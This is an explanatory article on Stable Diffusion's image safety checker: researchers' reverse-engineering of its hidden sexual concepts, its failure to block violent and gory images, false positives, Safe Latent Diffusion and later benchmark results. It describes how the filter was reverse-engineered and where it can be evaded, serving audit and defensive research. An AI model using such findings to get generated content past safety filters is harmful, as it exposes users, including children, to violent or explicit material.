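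The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. After publishing, they learned of a plain-text list of the concepts in a settings file from LAION, the group that compiled the model's training images. The file confirmed their method and supplied the two missing concepts, one of which concerned a child, a detail their guess had missed. It also lists five special care concepts, but the checker uses only three, and the reason for the difference is unknown.

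### Violence and the special care concepts

All 17 of the checker's concepts are sexual, so Rando and colleagues could easily generate violent and gory pictures with it on, including pictures of violence against children.

The special care concepts don't prevent this, because they only tighten the test for sexual content. Suppose a picture of an injured child matches a special care concept and scores 0.05 below the nearest of the 17 thresholds. The match adds 0.01 to its score, so it is still 0.04 below and the checker lets it through. The checker has no concept for injury to compare the picture with, so no adjustment of this size would help.

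Some sexually explicit images also got past the checker, and the researchers didn't need the list of hidden concepts to produce them. They concluded that the checker was probably unsuitable for applications that require high safety standards.

### Harmless pictures

Rando and colleagues also asked for harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

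This probably happens because CLIP places a picture near words that accompanied similar pictures in its training data, whether or not those words describe anything visible. The blocked pictures of Trump that the researchers show all exceeded the threshold for the concept "NSFW". People apply that label to many kinds of material, so pictures of a much-discussed politician could be close to it for reasons unrelated to nudity. Two abstract pictures in the same study matched both a special care concept and sexual concepts, which makes users' complaints about blocked fractals easier to believe.

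Fifteen images are too few to measure an error rate. For this one prompt, 8 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 75%. If the researchers also made 15 pictures for each of the other names, they could easily have missed a rate of 10%. The difference between Trump and the others is too large to attribute to chance, but the researchers found this case without a systematic search, and it is weak evidence of how often the checker blocks harmless pictures in general.

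More broadly, the researchers worry that a filter with such associations may be unfair, blocking some people's pictures more often than others'. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) also warn of inherent biases in this general type of classifier. Schramowski avoided using the checker for measurement because of its false positives, but gives no figure for them.

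### Reasons for hiding the concepts

The model card says the concepts were hidden to hinder reverse-engineering. Rando and colleagues heard another reason when they shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had integrated the model at Hugging Face: to limit users' exposure to explicit text. The team also acknowledged that the filter was "far from perfect".

The second reason is better, since a minute of computing was enough to defeat the first. But the developers could have said what the list covers without printing the explicit words. When a user asked for hints in the discussion of Lambert's description, the developers could have answered that the filter detects only nudity and other sexual content.

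Rando and colleagues accept that limiting exposure is a valid aim, but think the disadvantages of secrecy outweigh it. Their main argument comes from computer security, where a system should remain secure even if everyone knows how it works. They also point out that developers can't add protection against violence if they don't know the checker ignores it. The operator of a children's website could reasonably have assumed that a "safety checker" would block gore. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to notice if a company uses a filter for censorship.

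They recommend that developers document their safety measures, keep a public list of known failures, and name a contact for people who find new ones. Documentation also helps people who want to evade the filter, but this is a weak objection here because they didn't need the list to evade it, and anyone running the model on their own machine could switch the checker off.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

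Schramowski and colleagues proposed Safe Latent Diffusion, which covers more kinds of harm than the checker. It steers the model away from unwanted content during generation, so it doesn't rely on blocking finished pictures. Hugging Face added it to diffusers in version 0.8.0 as a separate pipeline, Safe Stable Diffusion.

At each denoising step, ordinary Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once without the prompt and once with it. The difference between the two predictions shows which way the prompt pulls the picture, and the model exaggerates this difference to follow the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, based on a text that describes unwanted content, and pushes the picture away from it:

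*ε* = *ε*₀ + *g* · [(*ε*ₚ − *ε*₀) − *μ* · (*ε*ₛ − *ε*₀)]

Here *ε*₀ is the prediction without any text, *ε*ₚ the one with the user's prompt, and *ε*ₛ the one with the unwanted content. The number *g* sets how closely the model follows the prompt. The factor *μ* sets how hard the method pushes back, separately for each element of the prediction. It is 0 where *ε*ₚ exceeds *ε*ₛ by at least a chosen threshold, so the method leaves those elements alone. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between *ε*ₚ and *ε*ₛ, up to a limit of 1. (The published formula for *μ* contains "max" where a limit of this kind needs "min".)

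The method also has a warm-up setting, which delays corrections so the overall composition can form first. A momentum setting then strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction.

The default description of unwanted content is a list of 20 terms covering violence, self-harm, drug use and theft as well as nudity. The list appears in full in Hugging Face's documentation, and users can read and edit it in the pipeline. This access is close to the openness Rando and colleagues had asked for. Schramowski also urges anyone using the method to state which content they suppress.

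To test it, Schramowski and his co-authors collected 4,703 prompts written by real users in seven categories of inappropriate content, a set they called I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"). Only 1.5% of the prompts contained toxic language, so a bad-word filter would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers generated ten images for each prompt and classified them with Q16, which covers many kinds of inappropriate content, and NudeNet, which detects nudity.

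| Setting | Warm-up steps | Threshold | Inappropriate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | – | – | 39% |
| Weak | 15 | 0.0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At the maximum setting, the share of inappropriate images fell from 43% to 14% for violence and from 35% to 6% for sexual content. The true results may be better, because Q16 also flags some harmless images. Schramowski puts that false positive rate at roughly 9%, about the same as the overall share of images still flagged.

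The method's drawback is that it changes what users get. For nudity, the medium setting might add a bikini, while the stronger settings produce something closer to a dress. People who compared pictures made with and without the method rated the safer one as equal or better in quality about 63% of the time, but a standard automatic measure of image quality got somewhat worse as the settings became stronger.

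Schramowski still recommends adding a check on the finished image, such as the safety checker, for sensitive uses like applications for children. The two safeguards work at different stages, so one may catch a picture that the other misses. Hugging Face has since deprecated the Safe Stable Diffusion pipeline. It still works, but the company no longer tests it or accepts changes to it.

### Later tests of the checker

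The checker remains in use. *InGuard* (September 2026), a paper on a newer safeguard, lists it among widely deployed image classifiers. Later tests give a better idea of its error rates than the examples from 2022, though their definitions of an error differ.

In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the I2P prompts through Stable Diffusion v1.4 with several safeguards. The table shows the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet classified as unsafe.

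| Category | No safeguard | Safety checker | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% | 10% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% | 14% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% | 10% |
| Shocking | 37% | 31% | 20% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% | 10% |
| Harassment | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% | 8% |
| Overall | 27% | 21% | 12% |

The checker removed about two thirds of the unsafe sexual images but only an eighth of the violent ones. The small reductions outside the sexual category may come from pictures that also contain nudity, or from unsafe pictures that the checker mistook for sexual ones.

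On two sets of prompts chosen to produce nudity, the checker removed 67% of the nudity, Safe Latent Diffusion removed 49%, and the best methods removed more than 90%. The checker removed less on openly sexual prompts (53.5%) than on innocent-sounding ones (72.9%).

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Meng and colleagues found 27% of images unsafe without any safeguard, whereas Schramowski had found 39% with the same model and prompts. Meng and colleagues also used automatic classifiers to score the images, and they were promoting their own safeguard, which came out best overall at 7%.

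Human labels are a better standard. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled about 10,000 images by hand, roughly half from the web and half AI-generated. They tested the checker only on the sexual category and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

The checker scored 0.785, behind only GPT-4V (0.847), a large OpenAI model that can interpret images. GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost about $20 to classify 1,000 images. The checker beat NudeNet (0.624), which is a reason for caution about studies that use NudeNet to judge it. For its main task, the checker was competitive with other small classifiers in 2024.

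The checker did worse on AI-generated images, which it was built to examine, than on images from the web. It scored 0.727 on AI-generated images, fifth among the seven classifiers tested on sexual content, and 0.833 on web images, where it came second. Qu and colleagues found that the checker and two similar classifiers often missed nudity in an artistic style and explicit pictures arranged in a grid. The human labels also have limits, since the three annotators, who also co-wrote the study, agreed only moderately.

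The checker does much worse when the test includes other kinds of harm. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that invited people to find prompts that produce harmful images, the checker flagged only 40% of the images that humans had marked as unsafe. The researchers note that the checker focuses on sexual content and is likely to miss violence and harmful stereotypes.

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers on 400 images that two people had labelled as safe or unsafe, to choose one for a study of newer image generators. The checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images, little better than random guessing, which would agree on about half. A classifier from an earlier study of unsafe images agreed on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service, on 89.2%. The study also covered violent, disturbing, hateful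 and political images and didn't separate the results, so it doesn't show how the checker did on sexual images alone.

Newer generators can also produce readable text, including offensive text, which Stable Diffusion v1 could rarely do. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, presented in 2026, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues tested the checker on pictures containing insults, slurs or sexual terms. It flagged between 27% and 46% of them, depending on the generator. The checker wasn't designed to detect such text, and the researchers attribute its partial success to CLIP's ability to connect pictures with words. Software that read the text and checked it for offensive language caught between 50% and 91%.

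An operator who wants to block violence therefore needs another classifier, but newer ones also miss much of it. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026) compares three current moderation systems on AI-generated images. OpenAI's system caught 68.6% of the violent images, Amazon's Rekognition 63.4% and Google's ShieldGemma 37.2%. None did better than chance at detecting stereotypes.
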